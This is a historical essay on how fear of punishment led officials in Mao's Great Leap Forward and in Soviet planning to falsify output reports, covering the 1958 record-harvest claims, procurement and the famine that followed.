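# Fear-driven misreporting to autocrats in the Great Leap Forward and Soviet planning

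## How a planned economy reported its output to its ruler

Officials in Mao Zedong's China and in the Soviet Union told their superiors they had produced large quantities of grain, meat, cotton and factory goods that did not exist. The state judged them by whether their farm, factory or province had met its target, and an official who admitted a shortfall could lose a bonus or a post and, in the worst years, freedom or life. The best-known case occurred during the Great Leap Forward, which Mao launched in 1958 to industrialise China rapidly. Local officials claimed impossible harvests, the state took more grain from the villages, and a famine followed in 1959–1961. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) puts the death toll at between 16.5 and 45 million. Historians still dispute how far the false claims caused the famine and how much Mao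 knew.

Both countries had planned economies. The state owned the factories, controlled the farms and decided what each should produce, so the top leadership in Beijing or Moscow (the centre) depended on written reports for much of what it knew. The most important figure was the plan target, the quantity that a factory, farm or region had been ordered to produce or had pledged to produce. Russians called the invented part of a report *pripiski*, "add-ons", for which the nearest English word is "padding". The economic historian Mark Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, treats these as a form of accounting fraud specific to communist command economies.

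### From the workshop and the village to the capital

In the Soviet Union the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, set broad priorities. Planners turned these into targets for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories, farms and offices. Reports of output went back up by the same route. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) draws on once-closed Soviet archives to show how much managers' pay and careers depended on these reports. A factory director whose monthly output fell one per cent short of target lost a bonus worth between 20 and 50 per cent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 per cent. The rest of the management team shared the bonus, so they too had an interest in the figure. Repeated failure brought reprimands, transfers and lasting damage to a career.

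Party investigators later established how one factory had misreported its output. On 31 August 1943 tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, reported to Moscow that it had met its August target in full. In fact it finished the August tanks on 15 September, and on the last day of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's target to produce. The provincial party leadership knew this, but its secretary did not tell Moscow and instead told the director to make up the shortfall by 5 October. The factory reported 100.3 per cent on 2 October but did not actually meet the target until 15 October. Between those dates, the minister for the tank industry wrote to congratulate the director on third prize in a national competition between factories. The workers knew the reports were false and began to grumble, which probably brought the affair to light. Everyone who handled the report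 on its way up stood to gain from it. The director kept his bonus, and the provincial secretary kept a reputation as a guardian of the plan.

A Chinese grain figure passed through more levels, from a village production team to the brigade, the people's commune (a very large collective farm, formed by the party in 1958), the county, the prefecture, the province and finally Beijing. At the upper levels, the first secretary, who headed the party committee, in practice ruled the area. Targets came down through the same levels. Beijing set the amount of grain each province had to hand over, the provincial secretary divided it among the prefectures, and each prefecture divided its share among the counties.

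The reported harvest then determined how much grain the state would demand next. According to Meng and colleagues, the government measured the crop after the autumn harvest and used its latest verified estimate to set deliveries for the following year. Verification often took more than twelve months, so a target could be based on a harvest two or more years old. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, emphasize that in 1958 the government began to base deliveries on the output that officials expected for the coming year. Under that rule, an official who promised a huge crop in spring raised the amount his villages would owe in autumn.

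During 1958 Mao attacked colleagues who wanted slower growth. Pan Fusheng, the leader of Henan province, lost his position because of his caution, while Ke Qingshi, a supporter of Mao's policies, rose to the Politburo. Lower officials learned that caution could end a career. *Hyping The Numbers* (2005), an unsigned Chinese essay, retells a passage from the memoirs of Peng Dehuai, China's defence minister until 1959, in which Zhou Xiaozhou, the party head in Hunan, described how the province's 1958 harvest figures were reported. Zhou told Peng that superiors had sent the figures back several times as unrealistic, until the officials below worked out that their superiors wanted a false number.

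Officials sometimes lowered the figures they received, though. In November 1958 the ministry of agriculture told Mao that the provinces had already cut the counties' claims by 20 to 30 per cent, and took this as a reason to trust its national estimate of 850 billion jin, or 425 million tonnes (one jin is 500 grams). The real harvest was about 200 million tonnes, so the provinces had corrected for exaggeration by far too little.

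### Compulsory procurement

False harvest figures did the most harm through procurement, the compulsory delivery of grain, meat or cotton to the state at fixed prices. The Soviet and Chinese governments both wanted to build heavy industry fast, so they needed cheap food for the growing cities and crops to export in exchange for machinery.

The Soviet system took shape after a crisis in 1928, when state grain purchases fell below what planners thought the cities needed and officials turned to coercion. Forced collectivisation began the next year, merging peasant holdings into collective farms. It was easier to collect grain from one farm office than from many households. *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* (Bernstein, 1984) records that rural officials called delivery to the state the "first commandment", which came before the peasants' own food, whatever the harvest. Until 1933 there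 was no fixed limit on what collectors could take, and a village that met its quota could receive a second and then a third because its neighbours had failed to meet theirs. Lev Kopelev, who took part in the seizures as a young man and later wrote about them, quoted a Ukrainian village head on his choice in the winter of 1932–33: "bring in the grain or hand in your party card."

In 1953 China set up its own grain monopoly, called unified purchase and sale. The state became the only lawful buyer and seller of grain and closed the private markets. Peasants kept back rations, seed and fodder, paid an agricultural tax and sold the rest to the state at a price the state set. Between 1953 and 1957 the state took nearly 30 per cent of the crop in a typical year. Most of this went to the cities, to provinces that could not feed themselves and to foreign buyers. Some went back to peasants who grew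 cotton or other cash crops or whose harvest had failed.

In March 1954 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party (1954) described the first procurement campaign as "basically healthy and normal". Two years later Mao conceded that in 1954–55 the state had taken too much and that the peasants had complained. By then the government had introduced limits. Under rules of 1955 it set a normal yield for each piece of land and fixed deliveries for three years on that basis. When disaster struck elsewhere, it could take at most 40 per cent of what a farm grew above the norm. Bernstein regards Chinese procurement before the Great Leap as moderate by Soviet standards, and finds that it left room for peasants to eat more. *1953* (2010), published in *Modern China Studies*, instead traces the famine to the state grain monopoly itself, on the ground that the state used it from the start to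 cut how much grain rural people ate.

On both readings, the state took a larger share of the crop after 1957. In October 1957 the government allowed exceptions to the 40 per cent limit, and in 1958 it began to count planned increases in output as part of the surplus. The state's purchases, before any resale to the villages, rose from 28.4 per cent of the crop in 1957 to 45.4 per cent in 1959, although the harvest fell from 195 to 170 million tonnes. China kept unified purchase until April 1985. By then, according to *Peasant Grain Marketing and State Procurement*, Chinese critics were openly calling it coercive and inefficient.

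### The missing checks

In a country with grain markets, a bad harvest raises the price of bread, whatever officials write. The Chinese government had closed those markets and set the price itself, so Beijing could not learn from rising prices that a province was running out of food. From 1932, Soviet peasants could sell some grain privately once they had met their delivery quotas, but factories valued most of their output at fixed plan prices, which did not rise when goods ran short.

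Soviet customers had reason to expose false output reports, but they usually had to keep dealing with the same supplier. Harrison gives the example of a steelworks that has a target of 100 tons, claims 100 and delivers 70. In a market, the buyer who was due the missing 30 tons could refuse to pay and go elsewhere. A Soviet buyer might sign for goods that had not arrived, in the hope of getting them next month. Employees who informed on their managers seldom gained by it and often suffered retaliation.

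Newspapers did not help the ruler check reported output, since the party controlled them. In 1958 the Chinese press was full of reports of record harvests. Soviet papers reported cases of padded output figures, but only those the authorities thought suitable for public instruction.

China's National Bureau of Statistics had no field offices and relied on local bureaus, which answered to local party leaders. The anti-rightist campaign of 1957–58, a drive to expose and punish people who doubted party policy, had also removed many trained staff. Fan and colleagues cite the memoirs of Xue Muqiao, the bureau's director, who advised his provincial counterparts to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the genuine data in case Beijing asked for it. If they followed his advice, some true figures existed in provincial offices throughout the famine. After 1958 Beijing knew even less, because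 it asked each province only for a net quantity of grain and left distribution within the province to local officials. Some of these officials fed hungry villages from state granaries without telling Beijing.

Padding output reports was a crime in Soviet law, but most managers belonged to the party, which had to investigate and expel a member before he could be tried. A secret decree of July 1946 ordered a "resolute struggle" against padding, and 160 cases came to trial nationwide in the nine months from October. By comparison, courts sentenced more than 5,000 people in a campaign against bribery during 1947. Senior officials who had known of a fraud rarely stood trial with the manager. Rulers could also check official figures against reports from the police and party inspectors. Chinese leaders toured the countryside themselves, but local officials usually staged what they saw.

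### The dictator's dilemma

Without these checks, a ruler had to rely on the word of people who were afraid. The more subordinates fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn from what they say, a difficulty known as the dictator's dilemma. Wintrobe argues in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1998 study of dictatorship, that force and bribery can get a dictator a great deal, but neither lets him know what people really think. He concludes that a more powerful dictator has more to fear.

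Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) dispute that conclusion in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* They agree that fear hides discontent, and cite the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu, who expected applause when he stepped on to a balcony in 1989, was jeered, and was dead within four days. But they argue that a strong security apparatus also makes it easy to act against opponents who may not exist, so a sufficiently harsh ruler can put police on the streets and survive without knowing how much discontent there is. This can protect a ruler's power, but it can't make up for a misreported harvest, because police can seize only grain that exists.

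### Three kinds of falsehood

Officials and managers overstated output to win credit or avoid punishment, which led central leaders to believe they had more than they did. Accounts of this history sometimes conflate these overstatements with falsehoods that came from other people and had different effects.

Peasants and managers also hid what they had. In early 1959 Mao described how villagers dug secret cellars, posted sentries, and ate turnips by day and hid their rice by night. He mainly blamed the communes, which were taking the villagers' produce without paying for it. Soviet managers hid spare machines, materials and workers as insurance against the next target, because planners who learned of a reserve would order them to use it. Concealment made output or capacity look smaller than it was and gave central leaders a reason to disbelieve true reports of hunger. In China this suspicion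 grew into a campaign to find hidden grain, which treated missing grain as stolen or concealed.

The same farm could both understate and inflate its figures. One cooperative in Zhejiang province kept its planned yield for 1958 at 730 jin per mu (a sixth of an acre) until it had signed a contract fixing its deliveries to the state, then raised the plan to 1,291. In the same year, a cotton farm in Uzbekistan sowed undeclared fields and used their crop to claim a higher yield on the declared ones.

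Finally, governments published figures they knew to be false, which misled the public and foreign observers rather than the rulers. In the 1930s the Soviet government used the biological yield, an estimate of the crop standing in the field, as its harvest figure. On average, at least a quarter of that crop never reached the barn, but the official method deducted at most a tenth for losses, and nothing from 1939.

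China's published harvest for 1958 is harder to classify. According to *Hyping The Numbers*, Mao settled on 750 billion jin, or 375 million tonnes. Fan and colleagues report that the vice-premier for agriculture had guaranteed Mao at least that amount in November. If both are right, Mao published the lowest number that his officials would vouch for. That looks more like discounting, scaling a report down to allow for expected exaggeration, than like a deliberate lie. The published figure was still nearly double the real crop. The government cut it to 250 million tonnes in August 1959 and to 200 million in 1961. *Hyping The Numbers* dismisses the first revision as an audit that had to preserve the claim that the Great Leap had succeeded, but offers little evidence of what the auditors believed.

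### Timeline, 1928–1985

| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | Soviet Union | State grain purchases fall short and officials turn to coercion |
| 1929 | Soviet Union | Forced collectivisation begins |
| 1932–33 | Soviet Union | Famine strikes Ukraine, the North Caucasus, the Volga and Kazakhstan |
| 1937 | Soviet Union | Stalin suppresses the results of the national census |
| 1946–47 | Soviet Union | Courts hold 160 trials under a secret decree against padding |
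| 1953 | China | The state takes over all trade in grain |
| 1958 | China | The Great Leap Forward begins; officials compete to claim record harvests |
| December 1958 | Soviet Union | Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, opens a campaign to match American meat consumption; Ryazan province takes the lead |
| July–August 1959 | China | Peng Dehuai criticises the Great Leap at a party meeting in Lushan and falls from power; a new anti-rightist campaign begins |
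| October 1959 – April 1960 | China | At least one million people die in Xinyang, a prefecture of Henan |
| January 1961 | Soviet Union | The Ryazan meat fraud becomes a public scandal |
| 1961 | China | The centre begins nationwide famine relief and imports grain |
| 1983 | Soviet Union | Moscow pursues an investigation into padded cotton deliveries in Uzbekistan |
| April 1985 | China | The government abolishes unified purchase |

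## The Chinese harvest of 1958 and the contest to report record yields

The contest to report record harvests grew out of a dispute over how fast the economy should grow. In 1956 the premier, Zhou Enlai, and the economic planner Chen Yun had halted an earlier drive for rapid growth, which they called "rash advance", after it produced shortages in the cities and famine in parts of the countryside. Mao resented this. In November 1957, after Khrushchev promised that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States within fifteen years, Mao declared that China would overtake Britain in the same time. In January 1958 he gathered planners and provincial leaders in Nanning and told those who had opposed "rash advance" that they stood fifty metres from the rightists, the critics whom the party had been persecuting for the previous half-year.

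*Mao's Great Famine* (Dikötter, 2010) describes how Mao held up an essay by Ke Qingshi, the leader of Shanghai, and asked Zhou whether he could write anything as good. Zhou muttered that he could not, and three days later delivered a long self-criticism. He made another in Chengdu in March, and in May he confessed his errors again before a party gathering of more than 1,300 people. Chen Yun also had to criticise himself. Zhou kept his post. Two other planners who had come round to Mao's view, Li Fuchun and Li Xiannian, joined the party's secretariat, and Ke entered the Politburo. According to Dong Fu's *麦苗青菜花黄*, a history of the famine in Sichuan, Li Jingquan of that province also entered the Politburo. Li Jingquan had won Mao's favour by sending large amounts of Sichuan's grain to other provinces.

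### How caution became dangerous

In Henan the struggle had begun earlier. Xu (1998), in *吳芝圃與河南大躍進運動*, an account of the Great Leap there, dates it to August 1957. The governor, Wu Zhipu, denounced first secretary Pan Fusheng's plan to reward farmers for bigger harvests as a programme for developing capitalism. Wu soon ran the province, and his supporters hunted down Pan's.

Lower officials who reported shortages risked prison as well as their posts. In 1958 the head of Zhenyuan county in Gansu and his deputy truthfully reported a severe grain shortage. Their superiors labelled them a counter-revolutionary clique and arrested 1,503 people, 333 of whom died in prison, according to *躍進型「統計」體制的形成及其後果* (Zhao 2000), a study of the Great Leap's effect on official statistics.

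At Nanning, the leaders adopted a planning system that raised targets at each level. The centre kept one plan that it had to fulfil and a second, higher one that it hoped to fulfil. The second plan was compulsory for the provinces. Each province then drew up a higher plan, which was compulsory for its counties, and so on down to the village. Committees also ranked every unit, giving a red flag to the advanced, a grey flag to the mediocre and a white flag to the backward. A white flag could lead to anything from a scolding to dismissal.

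In *大躍進中的糧食問題* (2008), a study of grain policy, the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng rejects the common view that lower officials simply deceived the centre. In March 1958 Mao told the Chengdu meeting to publicise dozens of examples of bumper harvests, perhaps a hundred, and the party newspapers went looking for them. But in mid-April officials in sixteen provinces told Beijing by telephone that villages had run short of grain or run out altogether, and in one Gansu county 735 people had starved.

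### The records of summer 1958

On 8 June the party's newspaper, the People's Daily, reported that a cooperative in Suiping county, Henan, had harvested more than 2,000 jin of wheat per mu. The cooperative was named after the Soviet sputnik, and "launching a sputnik" came to mean making a fantastic harvest claim. *"卫星"是如何上天的* (Lu 2008), a sociologist's study of village officials in the contest, counts 39 such claims in the national press between early June and mid-November. The table combines claims that Lu, Yang, and Fan and colleagues collected.

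| Date in 1958 | Crop | Place | Claimed yield (jin per mu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Wheat | Suiping, Henan | 2,105 |
| 12 June | Wheat | Suiping, Henan | 3,530 |
| 30 June | Wheat | Anguo, Hebei | 5,103 |
| 12 July | Wheat | Xiping, Henan | 7,320 |
| 22 September | Wheat | A farm in Qinghai | 8,586 |
| 12 July | Rice | Fujian | 3,275 |
| 31 July | Rice | Yingcheng, Hubei | 10,591 |
| 13 August | Rice | Macheng, Hubei | 36,956 |
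| 5 September | Rice | Lian county, Guangdong | 60,437 |
| 18 September | Rice | Huanjiang, Guangxi | 130,435 |

The national harvest of about 200 million tonnes of grain from 128 million hectares works out to an average real yield of some 1.56 tonnes per hectare, or 208 jin per mu. Some counties did somewhat better. Huaiyang in Henan harvested 290 jin per mu in 1957 and planned for 400 in 1958, as Li Xuefeng (2007) found in *淮陽縣「大躍進」運動研究*. The world's best wheat yield at the time was 1,497 jin per mu, by Lu's account, and the best rice yield on record as late as 2001 was 2,393. The Huanjiang claim would have meant 98 kilograms of grain from every square metre.

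Sources disagree about the first record. Lu gives 2,105 jin, as does Wu Xiaobo (2009) in a magazine article. Fan and colleagues give 2,015, as does Yang, whose book they cite for the details. Somebody probably miscopied the number, since the two figures differ only in the order of two digits. Either figure is about ten times the average real yield.

Yang accuses the People's Daily of practically organising the contest, since each new entry beat the last. On 15 June the newspaper told doubters on its front page to wake up. Local officials who expressed doubt faced a "debate", in practice a meeting where others denounced them. In August Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-in-command, sent staff to look into yields in Shouzhang county, Shandong. They wrote back with a slogan that the newspaper printed and people across the country repeated: the bolder people are, the more the land will yield.

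### How officials staged a model field

Officials inflated yields mainly by moving nearly ripe plants from many fields into one, or by weighing the same grain several times. In Huanjiang they did both. Workers dug up nearly ripe rice from more than 18 mu and packed it into a single mu. Early rice in the county actually averaged 685 jin per mu, so the packed field could have held about 13,000 jin. At the weighing, porters carried the weighed grain out and back to the scales more than ten times, until the total passed 130,000 jin.

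In Macheng, more than 400 people transplanted ripe rice into a field of about one mu. Reporters wrote that an egg placed on top of the plants would not fall through, and photographed four children standing on the ears. In Shouzhang, officials instead multiplied the planned number of plants per mu by the yield of one plant and announced a yield of 30,000 jin per mu. In Pingjiang county, Hunan, according to Zhao, officials swapped the figures for the good yields of 1957 and the poor yields of 1958.

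Few farmers believed these claims, so the pressure to make them had to come from above. One prefecture in Yunnan told each of its counties how many "sputniks", or record yields, to launch. In Liang's *亳县农业"卫星"经验汇集官修记*, a former official recalls that the province and the prefecture demanded record yields for every crop in Bo county, Anhui, and that the county later published a book of its achievements. Superiors in Linzhang county, Hebei, arrested the officials of four villages overnight for reporting their real harvests.

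At a township meeting in Yingcheng, Hubei, the party secretary wanted somebody to grow a single sweet potato weighing 10,000 jin. He kept more than 150 village officials in the room from six in the morning until five the next morning, without food or sleep, until one man agreed. The man planned to drain a reservoir and plant the sweet potato in its bed, which would have left the rice fields without water. His father and two uncles talked him out of it. Lu found only a few cases in which villagers openly stopped such a record attempt.

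The model fields themselves caused damage. Dikötter reports that villagers in Macheng pulled down some 50,000 buildings in 1958 to spread the mud bricks on the land as fertiliser. Procurement officials also demanded more grain from the village that had staged the famous field because of its record claim. More than 70 of its about 400 inhabitants starved between the second half of 1959 and the end of 1960. People from nearby communes blamed the village because its claim had raised their deliveries too.

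### From model fields to provincial totals

A few staged fields could not have misled Beijing about the national crop, but by late summer whole provinces were claiming implausible average yields. Anhui announced on 22 August that its early rice had averaged 1,000 jin per mu. Henan made a similar claim in September, and Sichuan in October. Fan and colleagues compare the 1958 harvests that 22 provinces reported to the centre with the figures established later.

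| Province | Reported (million tonnes) | Actual (million tonnes) | Overstated by (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 307.8 |
| Yunnan | 17.0 | 5.4 | 214.8 |
| Gansu | 10.0 | 3.4 | 195.0 |
| Guangdong | 30.0 | 10.3 | 192.1 |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177.5 |
| Hebei | 22.5 | 8.4 | 168.6 |
| Anhui | 22.5 | 8.9 | 154.2 |
| Hubei | 22.5 | 9.9 | 128.0 |
| Zhejiang | 16.0 | 7.9 | 102.8 |
| Jiangsu | 22.5 | 11.1 | 102.7 |
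| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100.4 |
| Fujian | 8.9 | 4.5 | 98.7 |
| Guangxi | 22.9 | 11.7 | 95.7 |
| Ningxia | 1.4 | 0.7 | 94.3 |
| Qinghai | 1.1 | 0.6 | 87.7 |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83.3 |
| Guizhou | 9.0 | 5.3 | 71.4 |
| Shanxi | 7.5 | 4.6 | 62.3 |
| Jiangxi | 10.0 | 6.6 | 50.9 |
| Inner Mongolia | 5.9 | 4.2 | 39.5 |
| Shaanxi | 6.7 | 5.1 | 31.0 |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13.4 |

The percentages are more reliable than the tonnages. The table shows a larger real crop for Hunan than for Sichuan, the most populous province, which looks like a mistake in the units.

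Yunnan, Gansu, Henan and Anhui, four of the seven provinces that exaggerated most, had leaders whom Dikötter describes as enthusiasts for the Great Leap, and the first three had gone through severe purges. Jilin, which reported most accurately, specialised in heavy industry, and its leaders had less to prove with grain. But a milder local leader did not guarantee honest figures. Jiang Weiqing, who led Jiangsu, had told Mao that if there were bad elements in the province, Mao should count him as their chief and remove him first. Mao laughed and let the matter drop. Fewer officials lost their posts in Jiangsu than elsewhere, but the province still doubled its harvest on paper.

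### What the statisticians did

The National Bureau of Statistics should have caught such errors, and its director, Xue Muqiao, at first tried to limit the damage. In February 1958 he told his staff that the bureau need not issue new forms and start a new survey for every political campaign. The next month Mao attacked the statistical system, which China had copied from the Soviet Union, for dampening popular enthusiasm. By June Xue was publicly saying that statisticians worked for others and should ask them what to count and how. The bureau told local offices to spend 90 per cent of their time on local tasks and to have the party committee approve any figure they sent up.

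According to Xue's memoirs, which Zhao cites, five or six provincial directors complained to Xue in August that their party committees had ordered them to submit false accounts and threatened to punish them if they refused. Xue advised them to please the provincial leaders but keep the genuine data. This protected his staff, but the centre would not receive the true figures unless someone there asked for them. Even the genuine data must have been poor in places. In Zhenyuan alone, the authorities removed more than 870 cooperative officials between July and September, and Zhao points out that these officials collected the raw numbers.

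In April 1959 the bureau tried to recover by sending up 100 reports on real problems in the Great Leap. After Peng Dehuai's fall that summer, it apologised for having discouraged the movement and wrote more than a dozen new reports to prove the party line correct.

### Tan Zhenlin's allowance for exaggeration

Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, knew that local officials exaggerated. In November 1958 he and the minister of agriculture, Liao Luyan, gave Mao an estimate of 850 billion jin (425 million tonnes), compiled from four regional conferences. In their report, which Yang quotes, they wrote that the provinces had already cut the lower levels' figures by 10 to 30 per cent, though another account gives 20 to 30. They added that, to be cautious, the government could publish their guaranteed minimum of 375 million tonnes.

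If the provinces had cut the lower levels' claims by 10 to 30 per cent to reach 850 billion jin, those claims had originally totalled between about 945 and 1,215 billion. The real crop was about 400 billion, so the claims should have been cut by 58 to 67 per cent. Tan's guaranteed minimum was only 12 per cent below the provinces' total.

Tan and Liao also argued that some villages hid part of their crop while others exaggerated, so the two errors would partly cancel out. They had no independent measurement to test this. The provincial reports in the table add up to about 417 million tonnes, close to Tan's 425 million for the whole country, so he seems to have accepted the provinces' totals almost unchanged. He was also a poor judge of the claims, since he had spent months touring the country to demand higher ones. Hunan had begun inflating its crop figures after he threatened to denounce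 it as politically backward.

Tan's estimate of 425 million tonnes should have raised doubts, because it implied that output had more than doubled from 195 million tonnes in 1957. Wu writes that the claimed harvest was almost ten times that of 1957, but 425 million is only about 2.2 times 195 million. Wu and Lu both state that Beijing published Tan's estimate, but it published the lower figure of 375 million tonnes.

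Mao shared the optimism, with some reservations. In September he told the leader of Hubei that the harvest had grown by several hundred billion jin and might double again in 1959. By November he was urging officials to report honestly, but he also called it "opportunism" to disbelieve the claims altogether. The missile scientist Qian Xuesen had helped make the claims seem credible by calculating how much grain sunlight could produce.

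### Decisions based on a harvest that did not exist

In August, Mao toured Xushui county in Hebei and asked local officials, "How are you going to eat so much grain?" He suggested that they plant less and work half days. In December the Central Committee resolved that over some years China could cut its cropland to about a third, and leave the rest fallow or plant it with trees and flowers. The area sown with grain had already fallen from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 128 million in 1958, and it fell to 116 million in 1959.

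The harvest fell from 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 170 million in 1959. At the 1958 yield, the 12 million hectares lost in 1959 would have produced about 19 million tonnes, well over half of that fall. The true share was probably smaller, since farmers tend to give up their worst land first. Belief in a surplus does not explain the whole loss, because the state had also taken away many farm workers.

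About 41 million workers, a fifth of the farm labour force, left agriculture between 1957 and 1958. About 17 million went into rural iron, steel and other heavy industry, and 16 million moved to the cities. This movement began before the claims of record harvests, but the claims encouraged it. In the autumn the leaders concluded that farming had outpaced industry, and put 90 million people to work making steel. Crops rotted in the fields because there were too few people to harvest them. Over the next two years more than 23 million additional rural workers moved to the cities.

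Net grain exports rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 1957 to 2.7 million in 1958 and 4.2 million in 1959, the highest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. Yang calculates that the grain exported in 1959 could have fed 24.5 million people for a year at the 1957 level of rural consumption. Communal canteens served rice three times a day in the autumn of 1958 and used up food that villages needed for the spring. The Chinese Academy of Sciences ordered six institutes to find uses for surplus grain. Within about a year their scientists were going hungry, and the academy had moved hundreds of researchers to the study of food substitutes.

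The false harvest figure also made grain levies look smaller to Beijing, relative to the crop, than they were. In March 1959 Mao pressed for procurement of up to a third of all grain. If the state had taken a third of the supposed 375 million tonnes, it would have collected 125 million, or 62.5 per cent of the real crop of 200 million. Officials in Beijing would have believed that the villages still had 250 million tonnes, when they had 75 million.

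Actual procurement in the year from July 1958 to June 1959 was much lower, at 55.7 million tonnes, or 27.8 per cent of the real crop. Yang says this was 21 per cent more than the year before, although his own table implies a rise of only about 7 per cent. It was under 15 per cent of the published harvest, which made the burden look light. For the following year, planners expected a harvest of 250 million tonnes and set procurement at 55 million, or 22 per cent. The real harvest was 170 million, so the same quota came to 32 per cent. Li Longhu's *Food and Entitlement* (2016) traces the same sequence in one district of Guizhou, where overestimated output led to high quotas and the state sold too little grain back to the villages.

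The amount of grain entering state stores gave Beijing a figure that did not depend on harvest estimates. On 4 October 1958 the grain ministry reported that the bumper harvest had largely solved the food problem. In the same report it noted that procurement since July was 4.9 billion jin below that of the same months in 1957, and that stocks were 6.8 billion jin lower. Six weeks later Tan sent Mao his estimate of a doubled harvest. In Guangxi, where officials had staged the largest sputnik, the authorities could not collect as much grain as their own figures implied. Wang (2019) shows in *廣西反瞞產運動的成因和影響* that the authorities concluded the peasants must have hidden it.

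## Lushan, the search for hidden grain and the deaths in Xinyang, 1959–1960

In *Intra Party Correspondence*, a letter of 29 April 1959 to every level from the province down to the production team, Mao (1959) told officials to set targets by what the land could produce and to ignore the figures in orders from above. If a mu had yielded 300 jin the year before, he wrote, another 100 or 200 would be very good, but talk of 800 or 1,200 was "mere bragging". He told officials to state exactly how much they had harvested, and attributed many false figures to "pressure from above".

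His idea of a realistic target was still optimistic. A rise from 300 jin to 400 or 500 meant an increase of a third to two-thirds in a single year, and the real national average in 1958 had been only 208. But Mao corrected some mistakes of the previous autumn. He put off the plan to farm less land and asked for extensive sowing over the next three years, although the sown area still fell in 1959. He also warned that boasting about grain would be "highly dangerous" in a country of 650 million people.

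Mao did not change the arrangement that had produced the false figures. He told villagers in the letter to ignore their superiors' orders, but those superiors could still dismiss or arrest them, and he set no penalty for demanding impossible yields. A village official who took Mao at his word had to hope that Mao would protect him from the county secretary. Three months later Mao purged his defence minister for much the same candour that he had asked for in the letter.

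### Peng Dehuai's letter

China's leaders met in July 1959 at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi province. A participant recalled in Time's *No Dissent* that the mood was upbeat at first and that the Central Committee seemed likely to correct the radical policies. The political scientist James C. Scott, reviewing two histories of the famine for the London Review of Books, wrote that most delegates wanted to extend the retreat from those policies, which had already begun.

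When Peng Dehuai toured Hunan in 1958, a disabled veteran slipped him a note saying that the young and strong had gone to the steel mills and that women and children had to bring in the harvest. The veteran begged Peng to speak up for the people. On 14 July 1959 Peng set out his worries in a private letter to Mao (Peng 1959). He began with the achievements of the Great Leap, then wrote that exaggeration had spread through regions and departments, that the press had reported unbelievable miracles, and that this had damaged the party's standing. He blamed such errors on "petty-bourgeois fanaticism".

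Mao circulated the letter among the other leaders and answered it in a speech on 23 July. In the version printed in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, he said there was "a bit of petit-bourgeois fanaticism, but not all that much". He then denounced Peng and his supporters as an anti-party clique. Zhou Xiaozhou, the Hunan leader who had told Peng how his province arrived at its harvest figures, fell with Peng. Scott lists seven leaders who had shared Peng's doubts but now sided with Mao, including Liu Shaoqi, Zhou Enlai and Tan Zhenlin, who had vouched for the 1958 harvest. Peng lost his role in the leadership but kept a nominal seat on the Central Committee, according to the translators of Mao's *On Inner-Party Struggle*. On 9 September Mao passed on a letter in which Peng thanked his colleagues for their patience and called their criticism of him "absolutely necessary".

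Peng had done almost exactly what Mao's April letter asked. He had told the truth about the exaggeration, in private, to the man best placed to stop it. The leaders who condemned him did not think he had his facts wrong. In January 1962 Liu Shaoqi told a conference of 7,000 officials that quite a few of Peng's concrete points were correct and that a Politburo member committed no error by writing to the chairman. *More Edited Records* (Schoenhals and Stone, 1990) translates the passage.

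Liu defended the purge on other grounds. He said that Peng had belonged to a faction around Gao Gang, a regional leader purged in the mid-1950s, had foreign connections, and had plotted to take over the party. Liu added that other people had made the same criticisms of the Great Leap and had every right to do so. Schoenhals and Stone point out that most scholars reject the claim about Gao Gang, and they see too little evidence to judge the charge of foreign subversion. In their reading, Liu wanted to bring other critics back into favour without offending Mao.

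In the summer of 1959 a county secretary could not have drawn Liu's distinction. He could see that a marshal and old comrade of Mao's had complained of false figures and lost his office. Mao had recognised in late 1958 that anti-rightist pressure was a major reason why officials overworked and underfed the peasants, as Bernstein (2006) shows in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960*. After Lushan he nevertheless launched a new, extremely harsh anti-rightist campaign and pushed it into the spring of 1960. In April 1959 he had promised honest officials that the truth would benefit them in the end, but under the new campaign they could lose their posts within weeks for a true report.

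### How missing grain became hidden grain

The campaign drew on a suspicion that arose in late 1958, when grain deliveries fell short. Either the harvest had been smaller than reported or somebody was hiding grain. In January 1959 Zhao Ziyang, then a party secretary in Guangdong and later China's premier, reported that a search in one county had uncovered a large store of hidden grain. In February Mao circulated the report nationwide with a note calling such hiding a serious and general problem.

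The suspicion had some basis, since villagers did hide grain. At first Mao partly took their side because the communes were seizing their produce without payment, but he was less patient about deliveries to the state. On 25 March, at a party conference in Shanghai, he called the shortfalls "in some aspects terrible". *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, Bernstein's (2013) review of a collection of party documents, quotes the remarks from a top-secret record. Mao said that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the crop, and that every province should copy Henan on the principle that "He who strikes first prevails".

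That summer he backed procurement of 55 million tonnes for the coming year. Scott quotes him as saying, "Tell the peasants to resume eating chaff and herbs for half the year".

After Lushan, an official who said that the harvest had been poor risked being labeled a rightist. Quotas were still based on the inflated reports, so collectors took what grain they could find and fell short. Officials could not say that the missing grain had never existed without confessing to a false report and doubting the Great Leap, so they claimed that peasants or village leaders had hidden it. They then had to find the grain, and when searches turned up too little, they used force.

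The force produced more false figures. Yang (2012) gives an example in *The Epicenter of the Disaster*, the opening chapter of the English edition of *Tombstone*. One brigade in Sanpisi, a commune in Henan, held four meetings against hoarding at which its own leaders were attacked. Under this pressure, the brigade declared 120 tonnes of hidden grain, but searchers found none.

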